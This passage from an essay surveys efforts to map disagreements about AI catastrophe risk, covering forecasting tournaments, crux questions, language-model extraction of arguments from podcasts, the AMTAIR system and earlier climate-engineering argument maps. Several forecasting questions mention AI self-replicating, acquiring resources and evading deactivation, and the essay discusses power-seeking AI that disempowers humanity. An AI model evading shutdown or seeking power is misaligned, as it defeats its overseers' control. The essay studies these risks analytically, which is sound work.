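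The project replied that the word "AI" also covers old-fashioned systems. A nuclear power might, for example, entrust retaliation to a simple missile detector, and such dangers differ in kind from those of a system that knows what it is doing. On timing, the project replied that users can change the period. This doesn't answer the question about takeoff, because a catastrophe within 30 years could follow either a sudden takeoff or a gradual one. In a further reply, the project conceded that parts of any shared structure will be "absolutely meaningless to some people and essential to others".

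This seems to me more a consequence of making a tree everyone can accept than a flaw in the tree. Everyone can accept the arithmetic because it contains no claims about AI. But people who argue about AI risk disagree mostly about causes and forecasts, and the tree has few places for those.

Suppose A and B agree on everything except whether alignment is hard. Both put the chance of catastrophe at 50 percent if alignment is hard and 5 percent if it isn't. A thinks it is 80 percent likely to be hard, and B thinks 20 percent. A's overall estimate of the chance of catastrophe is then 41 percent, and B's is 14 percent. The tree has no node for alignment, so A enters 41 percent and B enters 14 percent for worlds with one dangerous AI, and again for worlds with several. The crux feature then lists two or more moderate disagreements, although A and B have only one large disagreement, about whether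 alignment is hard.

Adding a node for how hard alignment is would fix this, but then everyone would have to accept a definition of "hard" and give separate figures for each case. Some of Carlsmith's reviewers were reluctant to divide the question as he did, and MTAIR mapped many disputed causes but never got probabilities for its full map.

Another solution is to compare probabilities on both people's maps instead of using a single shared map. The forum post *conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests taking another person's decomposition and filling in one's own probabilities, as Soares did with Carlsmith's premises. It argues that people find it much easier to correct a flawed model than to make their own. If A and B each did this with the other's map, they would get two comparisons, one in each person's terms. This takes twice the work, but neither has to treat the other's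 preferred distinctions as neutral.

### Eight weeks of discussion between skeptics and worried experts

The crux calculation identifies the claim that matters, but not how A and B could settle it. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, looked for cruxes that events would settle by 2030. In 2022 it had run a tournament with AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records). The two groups often agreed about the near future but not about extinction, and neither persuaded the other much. Critics suspected that the groups had not engaged with each other enough.

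*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the follow-up, which ran in April and May 2023. Eleven skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven experts worried about AI took part. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median worried participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side. Each of them had to summarize the other's views and then suggest cruxes.

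They were trying to explain their disagreement about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined an existential catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse of the economy or population lasting at least a million years. Permanent control by AI would not count if the human population remained large and prosperous.

Over eight weeks, the skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Six worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of the six gave political reactions to AI as their reason, and GPT-4 had just come out that spring. In a final survey, each side could list the other's best arguments roughly as that side would have, so misunderstanding probably explains little of the gap.

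Opponents who work together sometimes change their minds. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations reported that beliefs had shifted, 24 percent reported no shift, and 41 percent gave a complicated answer. These scholars can run a study together and see the result, whereas the forecasters mostly had each other's arguments to consider.

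### How much a short-term question can settle

The participants and organizers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and turned the best into 33 forecasting questions, four of which they studied in more depth. Rosenberg and colleagues scored the questions by value of information, which measures how much a person expects to learn about the catastrophe from the answer.

Suppose Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent and the chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030 at 35 percent. If AI does this by then, her estimate of catastrophe will rise to 28 percent, and if it doesn't, her estimate will fall to 15.7 percent. On the study's logarithmic scale, the answer would give her about 2 percent as much information as learning whether the catastrophe will happen. The worried group's best questions scored about the same. When each participant could pick their own best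 question, the median score was 5 percent for the worried group and 10 percent for the skeptics.

The best question for bringing the sides together was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best models can replicate on their own, acquire resources and evade deactivation. In the median pair, the skeptic put the risk at 0.2 percent and the worried participant put it at 22.9 percent, a gap of 22.7 points. If the answer is yes, the worried participant would go up to 30.5 percent while the skeptic would barely move, and the gap would grow to 30.3 points. If the answer is no, the worried participant would go down to 19.4 percent, and the gap would shrink to 19.2 points.

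Rosenberg and colleagues combined the pair's probabilities of a yes into 22 percent, and reported that the question should close about 5 percent of the gap, or 1.2 points. (Averaging the two gaps with that weight gives a reduction of 1 point.) Even this small reduction depends on combining the probabilities. The worried participant thought a yes was 31.5 percent likely, and with that figure the expected gap is still 22.7 points. People who expect new evidence to move them in a particular direction should have moved already. The gap shrinks on average only if a yes is less likely than the worried participant believes.

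The same rule limits the skeptics. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent can't consistently see more than a 10 percent chance of later raising it above 1 percent. For example, the median skeptic would raise their estimate to 1.3 percent if AIs killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, but gave this only about a 0.2 percent chance. Such killings would be a big surprise, but whether they happen is a poor crux because the skeptics expect to learn very little from finding out.

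Apart from the METR question, the two sides mostly wanted to know different things. The worried group's best questions were about alignment and war between major powers, and the skeptics' were about lethal technologies and AI that seeks power. Each side would also learn the most if people like themselves changed their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median worried participant's estimate would fall to 6 percent, and the median skeptic's would not change.

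Several popular topics were uninformative to the median person on either side, including whether US economic growth would average 4 percent and whether the government would require testing of AI systems. In other cases, participants disagreed about what the answer would imply for the risk. Ten thought that world economic growth above 15 percent in some year before 2070 would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no effect. Some took such growth as a sign of dangerously capable AI, and others took it as a sign that people can control AI. Two people could therefore give this node the same probability and draw opposite conclusions from it.

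### The deeper differences

The groups agreed about more than their estimates suggest. Both expected AI to surpass people at over 95 percent of economically relevant mental work by 2100. The median probability was 90 percent among the skeptics and 88 percent among the worried group. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the skeptics expected this by 2450. The skeptics thought that some important tasks would still need people, that robotics would lag behind, and that society might choose not to deploy powerful AI widely.

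The skeptics saw a 30 percent chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, and the worried group saw a 40 percent chance. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in well-being. So part of the groups' apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous is about when the harm would come, and a map that stops at 2100 would not show this.

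The groups also differed on questions broader than AI. The skeptics tended to list the many things that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the worried group listed the many that would have to go right for it to survive. Soares and Carlsmith had also disagreed over which of these lists to make. The skeptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the extinction of large mammals after humans arrived.

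The skeptics also gave less weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary replied that this is a difference in worldview only if the worried group also trusts such arguments on other subjects. If it trusts them only about AI, it may be making an exception for a favourite idea. Another reader suggested that the worried group needs longer arguments because it is predicting a break with the past. The institute lists the question for future research. Distrust of long arguments is awkward to map because it can be someone's main reason for rejecting the conclusion without being an objection to any particular premise.

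### Better questions and the first results

The institute also tested a way of finding better cruxes. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about which events would significantly change their estimate of extinction from AI. They turned the answers into 75 questions, and eight superforecasters rated how much they would learn from each. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites.

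The highest-rated question, whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet an ineffectual response, scored 6.3 percent of the maximum, while the best of the popular questions scored only 0.3 percent. The comparison is a little unfair, since people on those sites often choose questions that are interesting in themselves. The eight raters were also relatively skeptical, so the result may not hold for people who are worried about AI risk. Still, it suggests that asking people what would change their minds works better than using popular questions. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets the public forecast four of the most informative questions and say how each answer would affect their estimate of the risk.

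Most of the questions from the 2023 study resolve in 2030, so in late 2026 nobody can yet say which side forecast better. The median skeptic gave a 20 percent chance, and the median worried participant 10 percent, that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030. AI has since solved some famous ones, so this question may be answered early. But by the participants' own figures, it had no informational value for the median skeptic and very little for the median worried participant, so the answer should hardly affect the main dispute.

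In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that a follow-up that September found that both groups had greatly underestimated near-term progress, and that the superforecasters had given only a 9.7 percent probability to benchmark results that occurred. These errors are a reason to distrust the skeptics' late dates, but they are weaker evidence against the skeptics' low estimates of extinction risk, which also depended on doubts about AI's goals and about how anything could kill everyone.

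People may also be wrong about what would change their minds. The worried participants often said that particular AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, yet a few lowered them substantially that same spring because politicians had started to pay attention. After ten minutes on the question about two deadly AI events, their median estimate of catastrophe given those events was 37 percent, well above their usual 25. The median was only 17 percent when they spent about an hour on a more detailed version, so the same kind of disaster now lowered their estimate instead of raising it. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6 to 90 percent.

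## Extracting arguments from text with language models

The debate about AI catastrophe is growing faster than people are mapping it by hand. AI Impacts last changed its list of ten arguments in August 2024, so the list leaves out whatever Yudkowsky and Soares's book and its critics added in 2025. To test one of the systems described below, two people each mapped one short paper by hand, which took them four to six hours. The Lex Fridman podcast, where many well-known optimists and pessimists have explained their views in long interviews, reached episode 493 in March 2026. At two to three hours per episode, that is roughly 1,000 to 1,500 hours of conversation.

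Language models can get through that much text. It is harder to tell whether the map they produce shows what people argued.

### Reasoning chains from 493 podcast episodes

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used three language models to extract every guest's reasoning about the risks and effects of AI. A reasoning chain, in their terms, is a conclusion together with its premises and a record of how they combine. They sort premises into five types:

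- Factual: something is or was the case.
- Forecast: something will be the case.
- Causal: one thing brings about, changes or prevents another.
- Evaluative: something is good or bad.
- Definitional: what a term means, or what counts as an instance of it.

The type of disagreement suggests how people might settle it. They can wait to see whether a forecast comes true, and research can narrow disputes about causes, but people who want different things have to negotiate.

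The models first cut each transcript into segments of 10 to 20 minutes and summarized what the guest said about AI. DeepSeek and Claude did every task separately, and GPT-4.1 compared their work with the source text and made the final decision. The models then listed the guest's conclusions from each summary, found the stated and unstated premises, linked them into chains, and checked their own output for mistakes. An ordinary program checked the form of each chain, for example whether every premise led to the conclusion, but it couldn't check whether the guest meant what the chain said. It sent faulty chains back for repair.

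This produced 1,943 conclusions about AI risk, usually with four to seven premises each. Of these conclusions, 76 percent relied on at least one premise that the guest had never stated. Guests left about 40 percent of their value judgments and definitions unstated, but only 9 percent of their factual claims and 5 percent of their forecasts.

There were 87 optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral conclusions about existential risk. The models compared each optimistic chain with each pessimistic chain from a different speaker, 9,182 pairs in all. They first classified whether one person could hold both conclusions, and in 82 percent of pairs they classified the conclusions as incompatible. They then searched for the claims, one from each chain, that could not both be true. Finally, they labeled a disagreement derivative if it would disappear once the speakers settled another one, and a root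 if it would not.

### LeCun and Yampolskiy

The AI researcher Yann LeCun concluded on the podcast that people have overstated the catastrophic risks of AI and can manage them through gradual development and countermeasures. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy concluded that controlling superintelligence is effectively unsolvable in the long run, because nobody can guarantee permanent safety. The models found seven disagreements between the two chains, three of them roots:

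- Will AI advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up?
- If some AI systems go rogue, can good ones make the damage recoverable?
- Technologies have always called forth countermeasures. Does that pattern apply to a disaster that allows no second chance?

The other four derive from the first. For example, LeCun compares AI to the turbojet, which engineers made safer by refining it for decades, and Yampolskiy compares permanent safety to a perpetual motion machine. If they agreed on how AI will develop, the choice between these analogies should no longer matter.

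This is a much clearer account of the dispute than most listeners would take away from two long interviews. But in both the second and third roots, a claim of LeCun's conflicts with the same premise of Yampolskiy's, that existential risks allow no second chance. If LeCun accepted that premise, both conflicts would probably disappear, so counting two roots would be as reasonable as counting three.

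The models may also have missed a disagreement. Part of the dispute seems to be about how much safety is enough, which is a question of values, and none of the seven disagreements is about that. LeCun could grant that permanent safety is impossible to guarantee and still call the risk manageable, just as people fly even though nobody can guarantee that a jet engine will never fail.

### What divides the two sides

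On existential risk, the premise types' shares of root disagreements were quite different from their shares of all premises, so premises of some types were more likely than others to be the root of a disagreement.

| Type | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% |
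| Definitional | 5.5% | 4.0% |

Optimists and pessimists mostly disagree about how AI works and what it will do, and less often about present facts or values. The eight-week adversarial collaboration between skeptics and worried experts had a similar result. The method doesn't give this result for every subject. On jobs, forecasts made up 47.8 percent of the roots. On AI and human relationships, forecasts were no more common among the roots than among the premises overall, and values and definitions seemed to matter more, though there were too few conclusions to be sure.

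The boundaries between the types are blurry. The models labelled "there is no second chance" as factual, although it is about failures that haven't happened. They gave the same label to LeCun's claim that superintelligence won't arrive as a single event. Moving such claims to "forecast" would change both columns of the table.

The five types also don't cover disputes about what counts as good evidence. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen said on the podcast that arguments for existential risk contain no testable hypotheses, the same complaint that Barnett and colleagues make. The models compared this with Yudkowsky's account of how an AI might escape and classified the disagreement as factual. In another pair of chains from the same two interviews, a dispute about falsifiability first had a label that fitted none of the five types, and the researchers changed it to evaluative. Koçak and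 colleagues acknowledge the gap and suggest that this kind of disagreement needs its own analysis.

### Seventy mechanisms

The models also grouped the chains on each side by the causal story they rely on, producing 38 optimistic mechanisms and 32 pessimistic ones. The researchers then arranged these mechanisms by hand under five questions.

| Question | Optimistic mechanisms | Pessimistic mechanisms |
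|---|---|---|
| How quickly can AI become decisively capable? | 8 (21 chains) | 5 (35 chains) |
| Can people engineer AI's motives and keep control of it? | 12 (29 chains) | 8 (35 chains) |
| Is the danger human misuse, or AI acting by itself? | 2 (12 chains) | 7 (16 chains) |
| Will AI protect humanity or succeed it? | 7 (20 chains) | 6 (16 chains) |
| Is precaution premature or overdue? | 9 (19 chains) | 6 (13 chains) |

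The catalogue groups 193 opposed conclusions into 70 mechanisms, an average of fewer than three conclusions per mechanism. Thirty of the mechanisms, 16 optimistic and 14 pessimistic, each come from only one speaker. For example, one guest thought that talk of existential risk comes from prominent male scientists who fear losing their status as the smartest people around. Another thought that AI sex devices would make men unnecessary, as a step toward technology taking over from mankind.

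The optimists' arguments are more scattered than the pessimists'. They have 2.3 conclusions per mechanism, against 3.3 for the pessimists. The optimists' five most common mechanisms account for 35 percent of their chains, compared with 44 percent for the pessimists' top five. About half of the optimistic chains fall outside the first two questions, on speed and control, which most written versions of the case try to answer. This is decent evidence for the complaint that objections rarely address the same version of the case. But the scatter has some order, since each optimistic mechanism can be matched with opposing pessimistic ones under the five questions.

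Some of the scatter comes from incomplete merging. "No credible near-term path to superintelligence" and "Distant timeline reduces AI risk urgency" are separate mechanisms under separate questions, yet both depend on the claim that general intelligence needs breakthroughs beyond deep learning. An argument map would state that claim only once.

The models also sorted conclusions by whether the speaker was hopeful or worried, which does not quite match the two sides of the debate about catastrophe. For example, the argument that talk of a superintelligent uprising distracts from present harms appears among the pessimistic mechanisms, although it is an objection to the usual case for catastrophic risk. How often an argument comes up on a podcast is a poor guide to its importance. Only two speakers argue that developers will add safeguards step by step, yet Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises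 largely depend on whether that argument is right.

### What the human reviewers checked

Two doctoral students extracted chains by hand from thirty of the summaries, then judged the models' chains for the same summaries. In November 2025, at least one of them was only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 chains. In June 2026, after the researchers had revised the system, both students accepted 196 of 200 chains without reservation, and neither found anything invented.

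That is a good result for a hard task, but the review covered only the middle of the process. The reviewers compared the chains with model-written summaries, not with the transcripts, so they could not catch a summary that misrepresented a guest. They also didn't review the later steps, in which the models identified the disagreements and labeled some as roots.

People are also more likely to accept a reasonable reading than to produce it themselves. One reviewer had recorded AI researcher Andrew Ng's claim that AI would concentrate wealth and power as a separate conclusion. The models had made it a premise of a different conclusion, and the reviewer considered this a fair choice. It probably was, but choices like this determine how many conclusions are counted. The same thirty summaries yielded 109 chains in the first version and 200 in the second.

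The unstated premises need the most caution. The models supply them by assuming that the speaker's reasoning is coherent, so when a speaker makes a real mistake, the models may repair it. They found four root disagreements about jobs between OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the investor Ray Dalio. In three of the four, the claim on Dalio's side is one he never stated:

- Without deliberate policy, the harm to displaced workers will not correct itself.
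- Polarization and inequality threaten social stability.
- A change that harms many people calls for emergency measures even if it is good on average.

All three fit his call for an emergency plan, and he may well believe them. He might also have given other reasons if Fridman had asked, but someone reading the transcript can't ask him.

The corpus is a single podcast, and its host chooses the guests. The interviews run from 2018 to 2026, so the models may compare an optimist who had never seen ChatGPT with a pessimist worried about today's agents. The statistical analysis accounts for each conclusion appearing in many pairs, and still puts the excess of causal disagreements between 6 and 17 percentage points. But it treats several conclusions by one guest as independent, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The results describe what Fridman's guests said, and academic papers or government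 reports might contain a different mix of disagreements.

The output has no probabilities either. It identifies three questions for LeCun and Yampolskiy to discuss, but not which answer would change either man's mind the most.

### AMTAIR: from text to a Bayesian network

Meyer (2025), in *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, tried to extract the probabilities as well. The system, AMTAIR, is meant to do in minutes what the MTAIR project did by hand. A language model (GPT-4 or Claude) first turns a text into an outline in Argdown, a plain-text notation for argument maps. A program then writes a question for every probability the Bayesian network needs. The language model answers with the author's figure if the text gives one and with its own estimate otherwise. Another program then builds and draws the network.

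AMTAIR uses Argdown's plus sign to mark a cause, whereas Argdown uses it to mark a reason to believe a claim. The two can run in opposite directions. For example, a wet street is a reason to believe it rained, but the rain caused the wet street. Causes suit a Bayesian network, but the change leaves no natural place for objections. "Developers will correct faults" could become a node that lowers the chance of catastrophe. But "Human evolution is a poor guide to how AI training works" is an undercut, an objection to the inference from a reason to a claim, and would probably be left out.

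The thesis chapter *AMTAIR* describes two main tests. The first is a textbook example of three sentences, which say that rain wets the grass, that a sprinkler does too, and that people usually don't run the sprinkler when it rains. AMTAIR found the right three arrows and turned "usually don't" into a 1 percent chance. It put the chance of rain at 20 percent, and the chance that the sprinkler runs on a dry day at 40 percent. The sprinkler's overall chance of running should then be

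0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.322.

The printed table gives it as 0.448 and the chance of wet grass as 0.322, so the two numbers seem to be swapped. The chapter still presents the example as a demonstration of coherent probabilities.

The second test converted Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI into a network of 23 claims and 29 arrows, with over 100 probability questions. A printed excerpt puts the chance of existential catastrophe at 5 percent, in line with Carlsmith's estimate. But it also puts the chance of human disempowerment at 20.8 percent and the chance that disempowerment leads to catastrophe at 95 percent. Together, these two figures imply about a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, four times the stated figure.

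The language model appears to have attached the right number to the wrong step. In Carlsmith's chain, 20.8 percent is the product of the first three premises, while the cumulative probability that AI disempowers humanity is 5.4 percent. A Bayesian network calculates such cumulative probabilities itself, but AMTAIR also stores them separately, so the stored and calculated values can contradict each other.

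Meyer then uses the network to illustrate the effect of mandatory safety certification. The policy lowers the chance that companies deploy misaligned systems from 70 percent to between 10 and 20 percent, and the risk of catastrophe falls from about 5 percent to 1.2 percent. The chapter attributes the 70 percent to Carlsmith, but none of his six premises has that probability. The supposed reduction in risk is about a factor of four, roughly the same size as the contradiction in the network.

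### Carlsmith's numbers on the wrong premises

*Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a background chapter of the same thesis, lists Carlsmith's argument in six premises and credits the list to the earlier MTAIR model, so AMTAIR did not extract these figures.

| Step | Premise in the thesis | Probability in the thesis | Carlsmith's own premise | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transformative AI arrives this century | 80% | People can build such systems by 2070 | 65% |
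| 2 | AI systems pursue objectives in the world | 95% | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3 | They have incentives to seek power | 40% | Aligned ones are much harder to build | 40% |
| 4 | They are capable enough to be an existential threat | 65% | Some seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| 5 | Some are misaligned despite safety efforts | 50% | This grows until it disempowers nearly everyone | 40% |
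| 6 | Their power-seeking has catastrophic results | 65% | That is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The chapter gives the total as 5 percent, but its six figures multiply to 6.4 percent. Five of the figures are Carlsmith's, though most are attached to different premises than in his argument. The sixth is 50 percent where Carlsmith has 40, which raises the product from his 5.1 percent to 6.4 percent.

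The total is close enough that a quick check might not raise suspicion, but the individual figures are useless for finding cruxes. Carlsmith's least doubtful premise, at 95 percent, is that disempowerment would be a catastrophe. The thesis attaches that number to the claim that AI systems will pursue objectives, and it assigns only 65 percent to its last step, which is the one a reader would compare with Carlsmith's premise. Anyone using this list to find Carlsmith's disagreements with Soares would find ones that don't exist. An extraction therefore has to attach each number to the claim the author gave it to, as well as reproduce the author's conclusion.

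### Where AMTAIR fails

To see how far careful readers agree, Meyer asked two people to extract a network by hand from a 2022 paper on how near-term AI could contribute to existential risk. They agreed almost completely on the main causes and the connections between them, but their conditional probabilities differed by as much as 30 percentage points. This is because the paper uses phrases such as "may intensify cyber warfare", which one reader could take as 40 percent and another as 70, and no system can recover a number that the author never had in mind.

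AMTAIR processed the same paper in under two minutes, over a hundred times faster. Agreement between two people shows how clear the paper is, but it doesn't measure how well AMTAIR extracted the argument. The thesis gives no accuracy score for AMTAIR and mentions 70 to 80 percent structural accuracy only as a level at which the system could be useful.

Where a text gives no probability, AMTAIR is designed to fill the gap with the estimate that assumes the least, which is 50 percent for a yes-or-no claim without other information. These estimates are not neutral for a chain of premises, although the thesis calls them conservative. They make the combined probability depend on how finely the language model divided the argument, which is a severe form of the multiple stage fallacy.

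The thesis chapter *Discussion* describes a typical failure to capture an argument's structure. In the example sentence, the writer concedes that current methods might achieve alignment, then argues that economic incentives make technical solutions insufficient. AMTAIR might extract the claims about alignment and incentives separately and lose the connection between them, which is the point of the sentence. The system also has trouble with nested conditions, and with phrases like "this approach" when the approach was described three paragraphs earlier. It had not yet been systematically tested on contradictory, circular or deceptive texts.

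Meyer's best argument for the system is that some of its failures are informative. If it can't determine whether one claim supports another, the text's author may not have made this clear. The instructions to the language model also suggest extracting the same text several times, because the versions should differ mainly where the text is ambiguous. Comparing them would be an easy way to mark which arrows on a map need a human reader.

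### How accurately current models extract arguments

Researchers usually test extraction in parts. *ArgBench* (2026) has separate tasks for finding the passages that contain arguments, deciding whether two passages are related, and classifying the relation. It treats every sentence as one unit to make scoring easier, but a sentence can contain several claims. LeCun's single conclusion about catastrophic risks, for example, covers rogue AI, bioweapons and persuasion.

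Even telling whether one claim supports or attacks another can require premises nobody has stated, according to *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026), which compared models up to GPT-5.2 with human labels. *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026) reports that language models trained specifically for these tasks do best on the standard datasets, but that it is difficult to trace why they chose a particular relation. This matters for a map of a dispute because critics who find their objection under the wrong premise will want to know how it got there.

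Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, argue that models still struggle to extract a whole argument in one pass. The models lose track of the overall structure, and the same argument can legitimately be mapped in several ways. Their system instead lists the claims, picks the main conclusion, identifies which claims support or attack it, and then does the same for each of those claims. Separate steps add unstated premises and check for undercuts. The system achieves what they call reasonable performance on existing datasets.

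One of their examples shows how much interpretation this involves. The system turned a two-sentence textbook argument about a teacher who has to pass every student into eight statements, two of them inferred. The text says, evidently by mistake, that failing the students would result in them "failing to drop out". The system wrote that failing them would cause them to drop out. Any sensible reader would make the same correction, but in a text about AI risk, an apparent mistake might be what the author believes.

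Pirozelli and colleagues also found that no existing dataset marks unstated premises, so they annotated a small one themselves. A high score on the standard datasets is therefore little evidence that a model can extract the arguments for the 76 percent of podcast conclusions that depend on such premises.

The most relevant consistency figures for arguments about AI catastrophe come from the podcast study, which reports how often its models' outputs agreed on existential risk.

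| Task | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether two conclusions conflict (all three models) | 86.4% |
| Finding the same disagreement between two chains | 74.2% |
| Finding it and attaching it to exactly the same premises | 59.9% |
| Giving it the same type, once both had found it | 84.6% |
| Both matching the final decision on root or derivative | 72.5% |

With any map of this debate, two people working separately should attach a given objection to the same claim, and the third row comes close to testing this. The two models chose the same claim three times in five. They were trained on much the same texts, so their agreement may overstate their accuracy. But all the models in the study are weaker than the best models of late 2026, which would probably score higher.

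Small error rates still add up over a whole map. The network for Carlsmith's report has 29 arrows. If a model got each one right 90 percent of the time, independently, the network would contain about three wrong arrows on average and would be entirely correct only 5 percent of the time. At 99 percent per arrow, it would be entirely correct 75 percent of the time. A sensitivity analysis shows which few arrows could change the conclusion, so the others need less careful checking.

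## What earlier maps of disputed science achieved

Even an accurate map has little value if nobody reads it or uses it to make decisions. People have mapped other scientific disputes since the 1990s, often at much greater length than AI Impacts' list of ten arguments. Their experience is the best available evidence of what a finished map of AI risk might achieve.

### The climate engineering map

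In 2010 the German Federal Ministry of Education and Research commissioned six studies of climate engineering, the use of large technical interventions to offset global warming. Some methods would reflect more sunlight, for example by brightening clouds, and others would remove carbon dioxide from the air. *Ethical Aspects of Climate Engineering* (Betz and Cacean 2012) examined the moral arguments for and against researching and using these methods.

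Betz and Cacean, who worked at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, compiled a bibliography of articles, policy statements, media reports and popular books, and drew a first map with the argument-mapping editor Argunet. They presented it at a symposium and a workshop in autumn 2010, then revised it. Their poster version, in *The Moral Controversy about Climate Engineering*, numbers its central claims up to 15 and its arguments up to 106.

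At the center is the claim that research into a given technology ought to start immediately. The main argument for it has three disputed premises:

- The technology should be ready for use at some future time.
- The side effects of research are negligible compared with the benefit of having it ready.
- There is no better way than immediate research to have it ready in time.

Each premise has its own sub-debate, and the first has by far the largest. Opponents can attack a premise or argue directly for a ban on research.

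There are more than a dozen climate engineering technologies, and a separate map for each would have repeated many of the same arguments. The map therefore refers only to "technology T", and readers substitute the one that interests them. An argument may be strong for one technology and weak for another. For example, critics warn that if people reflected sunlight for decades and then stopped abruptly, the climate would warm rapidly and catastrophically. A supporter of machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air can answer that this applies only to methods that reflect sunlight, but a supporter of brightening clouds needs another answer because that method does reflect sunlight. A map of AI risk could use a similar placeholder, since an objection that works for a chatbot may fail for an agent that runs for weeks.

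Betz and Cacean did not recommend a policy. They thought that elected decision-makers in a democracy should choose the values and ethics advisers should explain what follows from each choice.

### What a position commits its holder to

The most original part of the study takes a few claims that somebody might hold, called a core position, and works out what else that person has to accept or reject. Accepting an argument means accepting all its premises and its conclusion. A person who rejects it has to say which premise or premises they consider false, but doesn't have to prove it.

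One of the study's four examples is a person who wants to develop cloud brightening now because it is cheaper and easier than cutting emissions. The main steps are as follows.

1. This person must reject a ban on the research, along with every direct argument for one. These include the arguments that research passes risks on to future generations and that the people affected have not given informed consent.
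2. They must reject the objections to the claim that cloud brightening is cheaper. One is that it offsets only part of the damage, since it does nothing about the acidification of the oceans. Another is that it becomes expensive once we count the indirect costs.
3. Preferring cloud brightening to emission cuts contradicts the thesis that emission cuts are preferable to climate engineering. The person must therefore reject that thesis and all five arguments for it.
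4. They must reject every other argument that takes the priority of emission cuts for granted, such as the objection that research would weaken efforts to cut emissions.
5. Wanting the technology ready commits them to denying that its use would be wrong in every case. They must therefore find a fault in each argument for that claim, including the one about stopping abruptly.
6. They must deny that research could wait another decade.

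In the third step, as with the missed flight, anyone who rejects the conclusion of a valid argument must reject at least one premise. One of the five arguments is that the generations that caused a problem should solve it, so cutting emissions is preferable. A supporter of cloud brightening has to deny either that principle or that it favors emission cuts.

The fourth step also removes an argument the supporter could otherwise have used. Some people favor research because it would reveal the limits of climate engineering and so remind everyone to cut emissions. A minister who calls cloud brightening a cheaper substitute for emission cuts can't consistently use this argument too. In a speech, listeners would probably accept both as good reasons for the same policy.

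Someone who holds this position can still, for example, accept or reject the argument that climate engineering could be the lesser evil in a future emergency.

Another of the four positions supports research into fertilizing the oceans with iron, which makes algae grow and absorb carbon dioxide, while holding that fertilizing them would be wrong. This position is coherent if the research is meant to expose the risks. But anyone who holds it must then reject every argument for having the technology ready, and must also deny that an international moratorium would prevent hasty use just as well.

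This kind of check would be useful in the AI debate. For instance, Barnett and colleagues would have to reconcile their claim that the case is unfalsifiable with the evidence they offer against it.

A weakness of this method is that rejecting a conclusion commits people to rejecting a premise only if someone has written the argument out in full, and Betz and Cacean did this for just a few arguments. They sketched the rest in a sentence or two, so what a person "must" reject often depends on how they judged a sketch. They admit that a debate has no single correct reconstruction, but they think this matters little for checking positions, because coherence is objective once the map is fixed. They are right about coherence, but the same position might be coherent on one careful map and incoherent on another.

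### Facts, values and the other five studies

Betz and Cacean also sorted the arguments by the kind of premise people are likely to dispute. Some, such as the religious arguments and the arguments about fairness, rest on contested moral assumptions. Others, such as the objection that research would weaken emission cuts, rest on principles that most people share but make disputed factual claims.

Betz and Cacean group the argument that climate engineering is cheaper with those that rest on contested moral assumptions. Economics can show at most that one policy costs less than another. To conclude that we morally ought to choose the cheaper one, we need a further premise about how much costs should count. Betz and Cacean acknowledge that their sorting was partly subjective.

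The ministry's advisers then merged the six studies into one report, *Large-Scale Intentional Interventions Into The Climate System* (Rickels, Klepper and colleagues). According to *Mapping the Climate Engineering Controversy* (Betz, 2013), the report begins with an overview of the map. Its chapters on technology, society and governance then state which arguments their findings bear on. A reader can therefore trace a technical finding back to the question of whether to do the research at all.

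This also gives lawyers and political scientists something specific to do. Whether research weakens efforts to cut emissions depends partly on the laws that govern the research, and Betz and Cacean suggest designing those laws so that the factual premises of the objections become false. The same approach could apply to AI. If an argument for catastrophe rests on the premise that companies will deploy systems they haven't tested properly, a law would have to prevent them from doing so.

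Betz concluded that mapping was very helpful in writing the reports, but that its influence on policy "clearly depends on whether the reports are actually read". He wanted to involve readers more actively through talks, videos or an interactive website. He doesn't name any decision the ministry made differently because of the map.

The map also went out of date quickly. The book came out in May 2012 but describes the debate roughly as it stood in spring 2011. According to its preface, 44 new articles on geoengineering appeared in 2011 alone. The authors called their work preliminary and asked for continuous updates.

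### Eight hundred arguments about thinking machines

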